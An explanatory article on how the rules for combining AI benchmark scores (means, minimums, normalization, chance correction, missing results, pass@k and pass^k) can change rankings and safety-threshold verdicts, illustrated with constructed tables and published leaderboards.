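# How the rule for combining test scores changes verdicts on AI capability and safety

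## What a test suite reports and how its scores are combined

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups measure AI models by running them on sets of tasks. One set may contain exam questions, programming problems and passages to translate, while another may contain requests that a model should refuse. A *suite* is a set of tasks whose results people report or judge together. Running a model on a suite produces a list of scores, which is hard to use when a company is choosing a model to buy or a safety team is deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. People therefore use an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many scores into one score, ranking or verdict.

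The usual rule is the arithmetic mean, which *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prevailing approach in benchmarking. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that most benchmarks adopt the mean without stating the principle behind it. Under that principle, a high score on one task can offset a low score on another, and a rule that allows this is called *compensatory*. Other rules do not allow it, and applying them to the same scores can put a different model first or move a model across a danger threshold.

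### From single attempts to a release decision

Evaluators usually produce a headline figure by combining results in several steps. A model's output varies from run to run, so they often give the model the same task several times; each run is an *attempt*. They combine attempts into a task score, task scores into a suite score, the scores of several suites into a verdict on a domain such as cybersecurity, and the domain verdicts into a decision about release. Each step can use a different rule.

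lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, the manual page of a program for running benchmarks, divides scoring into three steps: score each response, reduce repeated runs of one question to a single number, and aggregate the questions. By default, the program keeps only the first run of each question. Users can instead choose the mean of the runs or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, takes the mean by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Its other options include the median, the most common result, the maximum, pass@k and pass^k (the probability that all k attempts succeed).

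The rule for combining repeated attempts can change a task's score. Suppose a model solves a task in two of five attempts. Its score is 0 if the evaluator takes the most common result, 0.4 under the mean and 1 under the maximum. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns that this choice affects what the test measures and recommends that evaluators document it.

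When a test suite groups its questions by subject, the evaluator has to decide how much each group counts toward the overall score. Take a science suite with 90 physics questions, of which a model gets 80% right, and 10 chemistry questions, of which it gets 40% right. Pooling all the questions gives 76%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 60%. Inspect pools the questions by default and averages the groups on request. The same problem arises in indices of national performance. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that weighting individual indicators equally gives more weight to whichever dimension contains more of them.

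Some designers mix rules on purpose. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assembling evidence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its worst-case mode, the tool takes the lowest score a model received on each item across the test conditions, averages those minimums over a cluster of items, and converts the result into a grade band. If one item scored 90 and 40 under two conditions and another scored 80 and 70, the plain mean is 70, the tool's worst-case score is 55, and the lowest single score is 40. The tool's score is worst-case only within each item, because a good item can still offset a bad one when the minimums are averaged.

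### The basic rules

A suite has $n$ tasks with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, all on the same scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more of whatever the task measures. The scores sorted from lowest to highest are $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and $t_i$ is the threshold a model has to meet on task $i$.

| Rule | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ |
| Weighted mean | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$, with every $w_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$ |
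| Minimum | $s_{(1)}$ |
| Maximum | $s_{(n)}$ |
| Median | the middle score, $s_{((n+1)/2)}$; for even $n$, the mean of the two middle scores |
| Task percentile, at $p$% | $s_{(k)}$, with $k = pn/100$ rounded up |
| All-required | the verdict holds if $s_i \ge t_i$ for every task |
| Any-sufficient | the verdict holds if $s_i \ge t_i$ for at least one task |

Both kinds of mean are compensatory: a gain on one task can make up for a loss on another, and the weights determine how large the gain must be. With a weight of 0.4 on one task and 0.1 on another, one point gained on the first makes up for four points lost on the second. The OECD handbook stresses that people who choose weights usually think of them as degrees of importance rather than as these trade-offs, and that giving every task the same weight is still a choice of weights.

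No choice of positive weights fully prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting a failure on a critical dimension. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose system A scores 0 on one critical dimension, which has weight $w$, and a perfect 1 on everything else, so its total is $1 - w$. System B scores $b$ on everything, so its total is $b$. Whenever $0 < b < 1 - w$, A ranks ahead of B although A fails the critical dimension completely. Even if that dimension has 40% of the weight, A gets 0.6 and beats a B that scores 0.5 throughout.

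The all-required and any-sufficient rules turn each score into a yes or no before combining them. If every task has the same threshold $t$, the all-required rule is met when the minimum score reaches $t$, and the any-sufficient rule when the maximum does. This does not hold when thresholds differ, because a model's lowest score may be on a task with a low threshold. School testing has long had the same options. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares "and", "or" and "mean" rules for admitting children to gifted programmes, including how the choice affects the number of children admitted and the spread of ability among them.

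### Three models, five tasks

A constructed example shows how far the rules can diverge.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 20 | **77** | **90** | 20 | 95 |
| B | 78 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 75 | 75 | **72** | 78 |
| C | 99 | 98 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 72.4 | 60 | 50 | **99** |

A has the highest mean score, B the highest minimum and C the highest maximum. A is the best choice for a buyer who never needs task 5, B for one who needs all five tasks done passably, and C for one who needs only the first two.

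A small change in the weights would also reverse A's lead over B. Under equal weights, task 5 counts for 20% of the total. If it counted for 25% and the other four tasks shared the rest equally, B would lead by 74.8 to 73.4. The median is steadier because, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains, it depends only on how many scores lie above and below the middle, not on how extreme they are. If A's developer raised its score on task 5 from 20 to 85, A's mean would rise from 77 to 90, but its median would stay at 90.

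Task percentiles fall between the median and the minimum, and with only five tasks they are coarse. By the definition above, A's 20th percentile is 20 and its 25th is 88, so B wins at the 20th percentile and A wins at the 25th. Many statistics packages instead interpolate between neighbouring scores, which gives 20th percentiles of 74.4 for A and 73.6 for B, so A wins. Because the choice of convention can decide the winner, a report that gives "the 20th percentile" of a short suite is incomplete unless it states which convention it used.

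Published leaderboards show similar reversals. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked 54 models by their mean score and then by their minimum score on the ten scenarios of HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. The two top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. The translation test probably explains part of this. HELM Lite scores translations by word overlap with a reference text, which gives even good translations low marks, so ranking by minimum may be close to ranking by translation score. On a second Stanford leaderboard, with 22 models and five tests, the two top fives differed by only one model, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place by mean to twelfth by minimum because it scored 0.28 in mathematics.

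### Rankings, levels and threshold crossings

An aggregation rule can produce a *ranking* (A is ahead of B), a *level* (A stands at 77, or at grade 7 of 9) or a *threshold crossing* (A is above 70). Changing the rule may change one of these but not another. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long documents, ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply, and then by the arithmetic mean. The order barely changed, so someone choosing the best of the 26 could use either mean. The levels can change a great deal, however. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* mistakenly gives 50.6), so a model with those scores would meet a pass mark of 60 under the arithmetic mean but miss it under the harmonic mean.

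People who work with test suites regularly face four decisions. The simplest is choosing a model, which requires a ranking or only its top entry. A rule that finds the winner may do little to rank the other models. Rofin and colleagues applied several voting rules to 30 systems on GLUE, an older suite of language tests. Counting first places left 25 of the systems tied with at least one other.

Tracking and forecasting progress requires a level rather than a rank, because some model is always first and its rank does not show how much it has improved. The level can be a minimum instead of an average. *RAIL* (2026) grades the maturity of AI technologies from 1 to 9 by taking the lowest of a provisional grade and several caps. One cap limits a system in a regulated field to 7 unless its documentation states that it has certification. The output records which cap limited the grade.

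Developers' policies set thresholds for declaring that a model has a dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards. Test scores are evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold.

Approving a release usually involves checking several thresholds at once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states the argument in a standard form: the system meets thresholds $T_1$ to $T_n$ for use in a stated context, under an aggregation function declared in advance. Declaring the function in advance matters because anyone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can often pick the verdict too. In the table above, any of the three models could come first, depending on the rule.

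Release decisions often combine an all-required rule with a compensatory one. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial plants, first applies hard gates. Advice that fails any gate gets no overall score, and only advice that passes them all enters a graded comparison. The financial-document paper also recommends deciding first whether a system is acceptable, then using the composite score to rank the acceptable ones. This order addresses the problem shown by the proof about weighted means, because a system that scores zero on the critical dimension is excluded before its other scores can make up for the zero.

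### Why the minimum is not cautious in itself

Gilda and Gilda call the minimum the "conservative endpoint" among aggregation rules. They recommend it as the default for safety-critical evaluation because, they argue, overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. This reasoning is sound for a score that counts in favour of deployment. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The mean of 0.79 makes the model look competent and hides its weakness in factual accuracy, which is visible when the minimum of 0.41 is reported instead.

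When a test measures dangerous capability, the worse error is instead to underestimate the model. The minimum is never higher than the mean, so it favours low scores, and whether a low score is the cautious one depends on the decision it leads to. The three models in the table show this under two readings of their five scores. In the first, the scores measure skills that someone would need to cause serious harm, and a minimum of 70 or more raises an alarm. In the second, the scores are the percentages of test requests that the model handles safely in five categories, and a minimum of 70 or more is a pass.

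| Model | Minimum | As dangerous capability | As safe conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | no alarm | fails |
| B | 72 | alarm | passes |
| C | 50 | no alarm | fails |

Model A scores 88 or above on four dangerous skills but only 20 on the fifth, so it doesn't trigger an alarm that requires every score to reach 70. If each new release added ten points to the fifth skill and left the others unchanged, the alarm would trigger five releases from now. An alarm set at a mean score of 70 would already have triggered. If the same scores measured safe conduct instead, requiring every score to reach 70 would block Model A immediately, because it would be mishandling 80% of the requests in one category, and its high scores in the others couldn't make up for that.

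The reversal occurs because the failure rate is 100 minus the safety score. If $h_i = 100 - s_i$ is the percentage of requests in category $i$ that a model handles unsafely, then $\min_i s_i = 100 - \max_i h_i$, so the category with the lowest safety score has the highest failure rate. The combined score that shows danger soonest is therefore the minimum when higher scores mean more safety and the maximum when they mean more danger. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using mean accuracy for typical performance and "worst-case statistics" for risk assessment, but the worst case for a dangerous skill is the highest score, not the lowest.

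To combine both kinds of score into one number, the scale of one must first be reversed. The EU evidence dashboard enters a model's general capability as 100 minus its score, so greater capability lowers the combined safety grade.

A minimum sometimes suits a danger score. If causing the harm really takes all five skills, and nobody can supply a missing one from elsewhere, then a model that lacks one cannot do it, and the low score is accurate. *SciHazard* (2026), which grades how harmful a model's answers to dangerous scientific questions are, uses similar reasoning. Failing any critical item caps an answer's harm rating, however high the average of the other items. Otherwise, the average decides the rating. A grader who overlooks a single item can therefore make a dangerous answer look mild. As a partial safeguard, a failing mark on an item triggers a second, more focused reading, and the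 higher of the two marks stands.

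## Putting scores on a common scale before combining them

The rules above need scores on a common scale, which few test suites supply. One task may be scored by percentage accuracy, another by forecast error (lower is better, with no upper limit), a third by a program's running time in seconds, and a fourth by a rubric grade from 1 to 5. Averaging 340 seconds and a grade of 4 gives 172, a meaningless number that comes almost entirely from the running time.

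Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. On five tasks every score is 5 or less, while on the remaining task A scores 10, B 13 and C 15. Adding up all the scores ranks A first, B second and C third, the same order as on that one task, but leaving that task out reverses the ranking.

The effect follows from the formula for a weighted mean. If an evaluator multiplies the scores on task $i$ by $a_i$ and adds $b_i$, the weighted mean becomes

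$$\sum_i w_i(a_i s_i + b_i) = \sum_i (w_i a_i)\,s_i + \text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every model, so it cannot change a ranking, but the task now has weight $w_i a_i$. Every linear rescaling is therefore a choice of weights, and so is leaving the scores unscaled. If models range from 20 to 90 on one test and from 80 to 84 on another, the ranking will depend mostly on the first test, even though both report percentages and have equal nominal weight.

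### Directions, ranges and reference points

Measures where lower is better have to be reversed first. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, does this by putting a minus sign in front of the scores. This preserves the gaps between models, whereas taking reciprocals changes them. For example, running times of 1, 2 and 10 seconds have gaps of 1 and 8 seconds. Converted to speeds, they become 1, 0.5 and 0.1 runs per second, with gaps of 0.5 and 0.4, so the second gap is now smaller than the first.

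*TML-Bench* then applies *min-max scaling*, which subtracts the worst model's score and divides by the distance between worst and best, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. A drawback is that a model's scaled score depends on which other models were tested. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two tasks, B scores 80 and 66, and C scores 70 and 50. After scaling, A leads B by an average of 0.81 to 0.75. Adding a weak fourth model that scores 20 and 55 widens the range on the first task from 20 points to 70. This shrinks A's advantage on that task, and B now leads by 0.93 to 0.81, even though the original scores of A and B are the same.

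Fixed reference points avoid this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer compared versions of its model, rescales each score $s$ as $z = (s - f)/(h - f)$, where $f$ is a lower reference score and $h$ an upper one. The developer raised the upper references as stronger models appeared. Raising $h$ can lower a model's total even when its original scores are unchanged, and the report warns that totals are directly comparable only under the same set of references.

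The two references can also be too close together. If the lower one is 50 and the upper one 52, a model that scores 60 gets $z = 5$, and that one task can dominate its combined score for the whole suite. To prevent this, *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning systems, limits each scaled score to the range from −1 to 1. With this limit, scores of 52 and 60 both become 1. If the upper reference is a human expert's score, the limit hides how far a model exceeds it.

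### Correction for guessing

Random answers score about 25% on a test with four options and about 0% on one with free answers. The usual correction subtracts the chance level $c$ and stretches what is left back to 100:

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - c}{100 - c}.$$

In this constructed case, task 1 has four options and task 2 has free answers.

| Model | Task 1, raw | Task 1, corrected | Task 2 | Raw mean | Corrected mean |
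|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 60 | 20 | 45 | **40** |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 52 | **46** | 36 |

The correction multiplies gaps on task 1 by 4/3, so P's lead there grows from 30 points to 40. Q's lead on task 2 stays at 32.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested more than 7,000 models, adopted this correction in its second version. Alina Lozovskaia, one of its maintainers, told InfoQ (2024) that the correction shifts the relative weight of each benchmark. Under the formula, the weight of a two-option test doubles, while that of a ten-option test rises by one ninth. Hugging Face's announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, reports that the hardest tests by raw average were a mathematics test and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but that after correction GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, replaced MMLU-Pro.

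In Hugging Face's example, correcting for chance reverses the ranking of two models only if the evaluator also raises below-chance scores to zero. Model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40, so A leads on the raw means by 26 to 25. Rescaling the two-option test so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100 changes A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to −20, and A still leads, by 2 to −5. Raising B's −20 to zero puts B ahead, by 5 to 2. This is probably right when the 40 is just the result of unlucky guessing, but it is a separate decision from correcting for chance.

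The assumed chance level can be wrong. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a user named ekurtic pointed out that the leaderboard assumed ten options per question, although about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. True chance is therefore between 10.2% and 14%, not 10%. The maintainers agreed. ekurtic proposed grouping questions by number of options, correcting each group's score for chance, and then averaging the groups. This would fix the chance level but give the few three-option questions as much weight as the ten-option majority.

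### The dispute over geometric means

Another way to remove units is to divide each result by a baseline's result on the same task. Suppose model X scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and model Y scores 20 on both.

| Comparison | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y relative to X | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| X relative to Y | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

With X as the baseline, the arithmetic mean puts Y ahead by 1.25 to 1. With Y as the baseline, it puts X ahead by the same margin. The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers, gives a tie both times. In 1986 Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on comparing computers, that normalized results call for the geometric mean. Their case rests on an identity. For scores $x_i$ and baseline results $r_i$,

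$$\Big(\prod_i \frac{x_i}{r_i}\Big)^{1/n} = \frac{\big(\prod_i x_i\big)^{1/n}}{\big(\prod_i r_i\big)^{1/n}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every model, so the choice of baseline cannot affect which model leads or by what ratio. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) notes that neither the arithmetic nor the harmonic mean has this property.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scores each agent by the arithmetic mean of the share of running time it saves. The order of two of the agents depends on the baseline. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads GLM-5.3 by 40.1 to 39.7 against the original programs, but GLM-5.3 leads by 38.3 to 37.7 against versions with only their configuration tuned. These gaps are within the noise between runs, but a leaderboard would still rank the agents by them.

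Smith (1988) published a reply to Fleming and Wallace two years later, in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. Smith started from the premise that the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it needs for a given amount of work. Smith agreed that the geometric mean is consistent across baselines, but called it "consistently wrong". In Smith's example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each.

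| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | **40** |
| Arithmetic mean, million operations per second | **50.1** | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | **5.0** |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | **5.0** |

The arithmetic mean of the speeds ranks the computers in exactly the reverse order of total time. The geometric mean ties computers 1 and 2, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean gives the same ranking as total time, because for equal amounts of work it equals total operations divided by total seconds. Smith also used a table of times from Fleming and Wallace's own paper. With the weights given there, processor Y is the slowest of three by weighted mean time (38, against 28 and 32) but the fastest by geometric mean (23.0,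 against 26.4 and 30.3). Smith recommends adding up the times first and dividing by a baseline afterwards, if at all.

Smith's method also breaks the tie between X and Y. If their scores are problems solved per hour, and both tasks contain the same number of problems, Y finishes both tasks in 80% of the time X takes.

Smith is right when the results share a unit that can be added up, such as seconds or dollars, and the suite resembles the work someone will do. If the suite doesn't resemble that work, a total gives the most weight to whichever program runs longest. Some results have no meaningful total. *fev-bench* (2025) compares forecasting models on 100 tasks from different fields. Summing the errors would make little sense, so it takes the geometric mean of each model's errors relative to a simple baseline. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and comparisons between models are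 independent of the baseline only if no ratio reaches those limits.

The choice of mean can determine whether an AI tool appears to save time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a statistical model of tasks done with and without an AI tool, in which the tool helps more on long tasks. The arithmetic mean of the ratios of time with the tool to time without it shows a 20.9% increase, and the geometric mean shows a 10.5% increase, but total time falls by 10.4%. The paper recommends comparing totals because managers want to know about total hours.

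*Accelerate Bench* contains a similar reversal between its two leading agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of running time on average, against 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 against 3.83. Opus gained more from its largest speedups, which count for more in the geometric mean. Going from 10 times faster to 20 times faster doubles the speedup but raises the time saved only from 90% to 95%.

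Some designers think the geometric mean still gives large gains too much weight. *GSO* (2025), another test of code optimization, gives the example of speedups of 0.1 and 1,000, which have a geometric mean of 10 even though one program now runs ten times slower. It uses the harmonic mean instead, which is 0.2 for the same pair. But the harmonic mean can give a few poor results most of the weight. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) compares agents' speedups with a human expert's on 498 tasks, and its leaderboard combines them by harmonic mean. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of a submission's score weight. When they limited the penalty for a very slow result, six of eight submissions changed rank.

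### Four leaderboards re-ranked

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, applied geometric and harmonic means to four language leaderboards as they stood in May 2021. The human baseline rose from 16th place to 1st on GLUE. On SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, it rose from 3rd to 1st, ahead of the model DeBERTa. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE. The order did not change on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual suites.

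The SuperGLUE ranking changed because of the choice of tests, not the type of mean. The official arithmetic means, 89.8 for humans and 90.3 for DeBERTa, cover eight tasks. The new means add two diagnostic tests on which humans did much better. A plain sum over all ten columns also puts humans first, by 894.4 to 882.6. Over the original eight tasks, the geometric mean leaves DeBERTa ahead, by 89.9 to 89.1. On the eight GLUE columns for which the paper prints scores, DeBERTa beats the human baseline under all three means.

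### Missing results

XTREME has no human score for one of its four categories, sentence retrieval, so the human average of 93.3 covers three categories while the models' averages cover four. The paper's table lists 0.00001 for the missing score. Including that number would lower the human geometric mean from 93.2 to 1.7 and move humans from first place to last.

When an average includes only the available results, a developer can raise it by leaving out any score below the average. For example, a model with scores of 90, 85 and 40 has a mean of about 72, which is lower than the mean of about 78 for a rival with 80, 80 and 75. If the first model's developer reports only the 90 and 85, its mean rises to 87.5 and it ranks above the rival.

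Software can do the same by accident. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that some released evaluators scored only the answers they could parse, which sometimes covered a small fraction of the questions. If a program can parse 20 answers out of 100 and 18 of those are right, it reports 90%, though 18% would be fairer. *TML-Bench* takes the median of an agent's first five successful runs, so failed runs don't lower that score.

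Counting every missing result as a failure isn't always right either. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety classifiers stopped three of Opus's runs, and Liu and colleagues scored them as zero. Opus saved 59.4% across all 32 tasks with those zeros included, and 65.6% on the other 29. A customer who would meet the same classifiers should use 59.4%, while someone asking what the model can do should treat the three runs as missing. Either way, 65.6% isn't comparable with Sonnet's 67.4%, which covers all 32 tasks.

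Comparing models only on tests they share removes that mismatch. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast AI-written bug fixes run, compares four models on the cases that all four solved, and also pair by pair. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) reports the fraction of tasks solved separately from the speedup, because an unsolved task has no speedup. However, the shared set usually over-represents easy tasks, and it shrinks as more models are added.

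*fev-bench* instead fills in substitute scores. If a model crashes on a task, it receives the baseline's score. If its developer reports having trained on a task's data, it receives the score of an older model with no such overlap. This keeps every model on the same 100 tasks and limits the penalty for honest disclosure. As a check, dropping ten affected tasks and one model with too many overlaps left the ranking of the other models unchanged.

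When a run fails, it is easy to fill in the missing score with a value that favours one's own method. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that many studies don't report how they handled failed runs, and that there are several defensible ways to do so. One existing rule assigns the worst possible value once a method fails in more than 20% of runs, so a single extra failure can ruin its result. The paper suggests mixing in a poor score in proportion to the share of runs that failed.

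*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) uses ranks to compare systems when some results are missing. For each task, it considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and counts how often each system beats each other one. An untested system lands in the middle on average, so a developer who expects to come last on a test would still gain by skipping it. Latent scores, which a later section covers, can also be estimated when some tests are missing.

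If nothing justifies a particular value for a missing score, the evaluator can try the lowest and highest possible values. With scores of 90 and 85 out of 100 and a third missing, the mean lies between 58 and 92. A verdict that holds at both ends of that range doesn't depend on the missing score. For a test of dangerous capability, the cautious choice is the highest value.

### Checks before combining

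1. Make sure that a higher number means the same thing on every test, and record how any reversal was done.
2. Run something trivial through each test, such as random answers or an unmodified program, to find its real zero. Liu and colleagues did this with all 32 original programs and measured speedups between 0.923 and 1.017, close to the expected 1.
3. Multiply each test's weight by the standard deviation of the models' scores on it. If one product dwarfs the rest, that test is deciding the ranking.
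4. Count the questions or runs behind every score, including refusals, crashes and unreadable answers, and confirm that all models faced the same set.
5. Write down the reference scores and their date, then repeat the calculation with another reasonable reference. If the winner changes, publish the separate scores along with the total.

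## Combining repeated attempts at the same task

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model has some probability of solving a task on each attempt. The common rules for combining attempts turn that probability into very different task scores.

### Three measures and how to estimate them

Let $p$ be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt at a task. If attempts are independent, the model fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$ and succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. This gives three measures:

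$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@k applies the any-sufficient rule to attempts, and pass^k applies the all-required rule. When $k=1$, both equal $p$, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. As $k$ grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. Evaluators usually average these values across tasks to score the suite.

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how reliably agents complete long tasks, reports 61% at pass@1 and 25% at "pass@8" for one model. Pass@8 is the chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and extra attempts cannot lower that chance. The 25% is therefore a pass^8 score, which is the chance of succeeding in all eight.

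In practice $p$ is unknown, and the evaluator has only $n$ attempts with $c$ successes. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of those attempts. In $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them every attempt is a failure, and in $\binom{c}{k}$ every attempt is a success. Counting the groups gives an estimate of each measure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

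*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the pass@k estimator to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and its estimator.

Suppose a model succeeds once in 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1/16, or 0.0625. Its estimated pass@12 is $1-\binom{15}{12}/\binom{16}{12} = 1 - 455/1820 = 0.75$, because three quarters of all groups of 12 attempts include the one success. At $k=16$ the estimate is 1, so a rule that requires at least one success in 16 attempts counts the task as a full pass.

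Chen and colleagues show that skipping the counting and putting $c/n$ into the formulas in place of $p$ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. For example, two attempts at a task with $p=0.5$ produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The counting estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 respectively, which averages 0.75, while the shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages 0.625. The shortcut overestimates pass^2, averaging 0.375 when the true value is 0.25.

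An unbiased estimate can still be very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026), a simulator for testing agents, gives an example with 8 successes in 10 attempts. It estimates pass^8 at 2.2% and describes this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But a model with a true success rate of 80% succeeds eight times in a row 17% of the time. With ten attempts, the estimator returns 0% for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. For a model with an 80% success rate, these estimates average 17% over many repetitions of the test, but no single test can return that figure. Running many more attempts than $k$ narrows the gaps between possible estimates.

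### When the measures disagree

In a hypothetical example, Model 1 always solves half the tasks in a suite and never the rest. Model 2 solves each task 40% of the time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass^2 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | **0.64** | **0.994** | 0.16 | 0.0001 |

Model 1 leads on a single attempt, but Model 2 moves ahead on pass@k with two attempts. Under pass^10, Model 2 looks almost useless. Pass@1 depends only on a model's average success rate, but with more than one attempt, pass@k and pass^k also depend on how its successes are spread across the tasks. For a given average, an even spread gives the highest pass@k and the lowest pass^k.

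Real models lie between these extremes. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a good number of them nearly every time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a reversal much like the constructed one. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. After each attempt, a program checked the records and counted a pass only if the agent had made every required change and no others.

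| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | **66.5%** | 79.1% | **47.5%** |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | **93.9%** | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are too close to separate on pass@1. Astra solved more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 if a task counts only when all 20 attempts succeed, but Kimi-K3 solved 116 more if one success is enough. Astra succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. Opus 5 ranked first of the 18 models on pass@1 and on tasks solved every time, but ninth on tasks solved at least once.

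The last column uses the paper's counts of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues also report a pass^20 score, but they chose the biased shortcut for it because the counting estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so barely distinguishes weak models. The shortcut raises Kimi-K3's score from 13.4% to 17.6%. Opus 5's reported score equals its exact count, which suggests that the table mixes the two methods, so the counts are safer to compare.

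### Matching the measure to the use

Pass@1 is the right measure for a user who asks once and accepts the answer. It describes typical use, and most test suites report it.

Pass^k suits work in which one failure is expensive, such as making thousands of changes to customers' insurance policies a year. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, adopts it because plant operators need consistent behaviour and cannot simply run the agent again. By default, however, it reports pass^1, the ordinary success rate, which does not measure consistency. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, reports both pass@3 and pass^3. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once in three attempts and 31% right all three times.

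Pass^k measures success on the same task repeated $k$ times, not on different requests from $k$ customers. Model 1 has a pass^8 of 0.5, but its probability of satisfying eight customers with randomly chosen tasks is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. For pass^8 to apply to the eight users in a row that *AgentWorld* describes, they would all have to make the same request.

Pass@k is a suitable measure when someone can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked. A programmer with good automatic tests can do this, and an intruder trying to get into a computer system quickly finds out whether an attempt succeeded. For dangerous capabilities, pass@1 can therefore understate what a persistent person could do with the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated use of the current model and puts no bound on performance after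 further training.

### When retries help less

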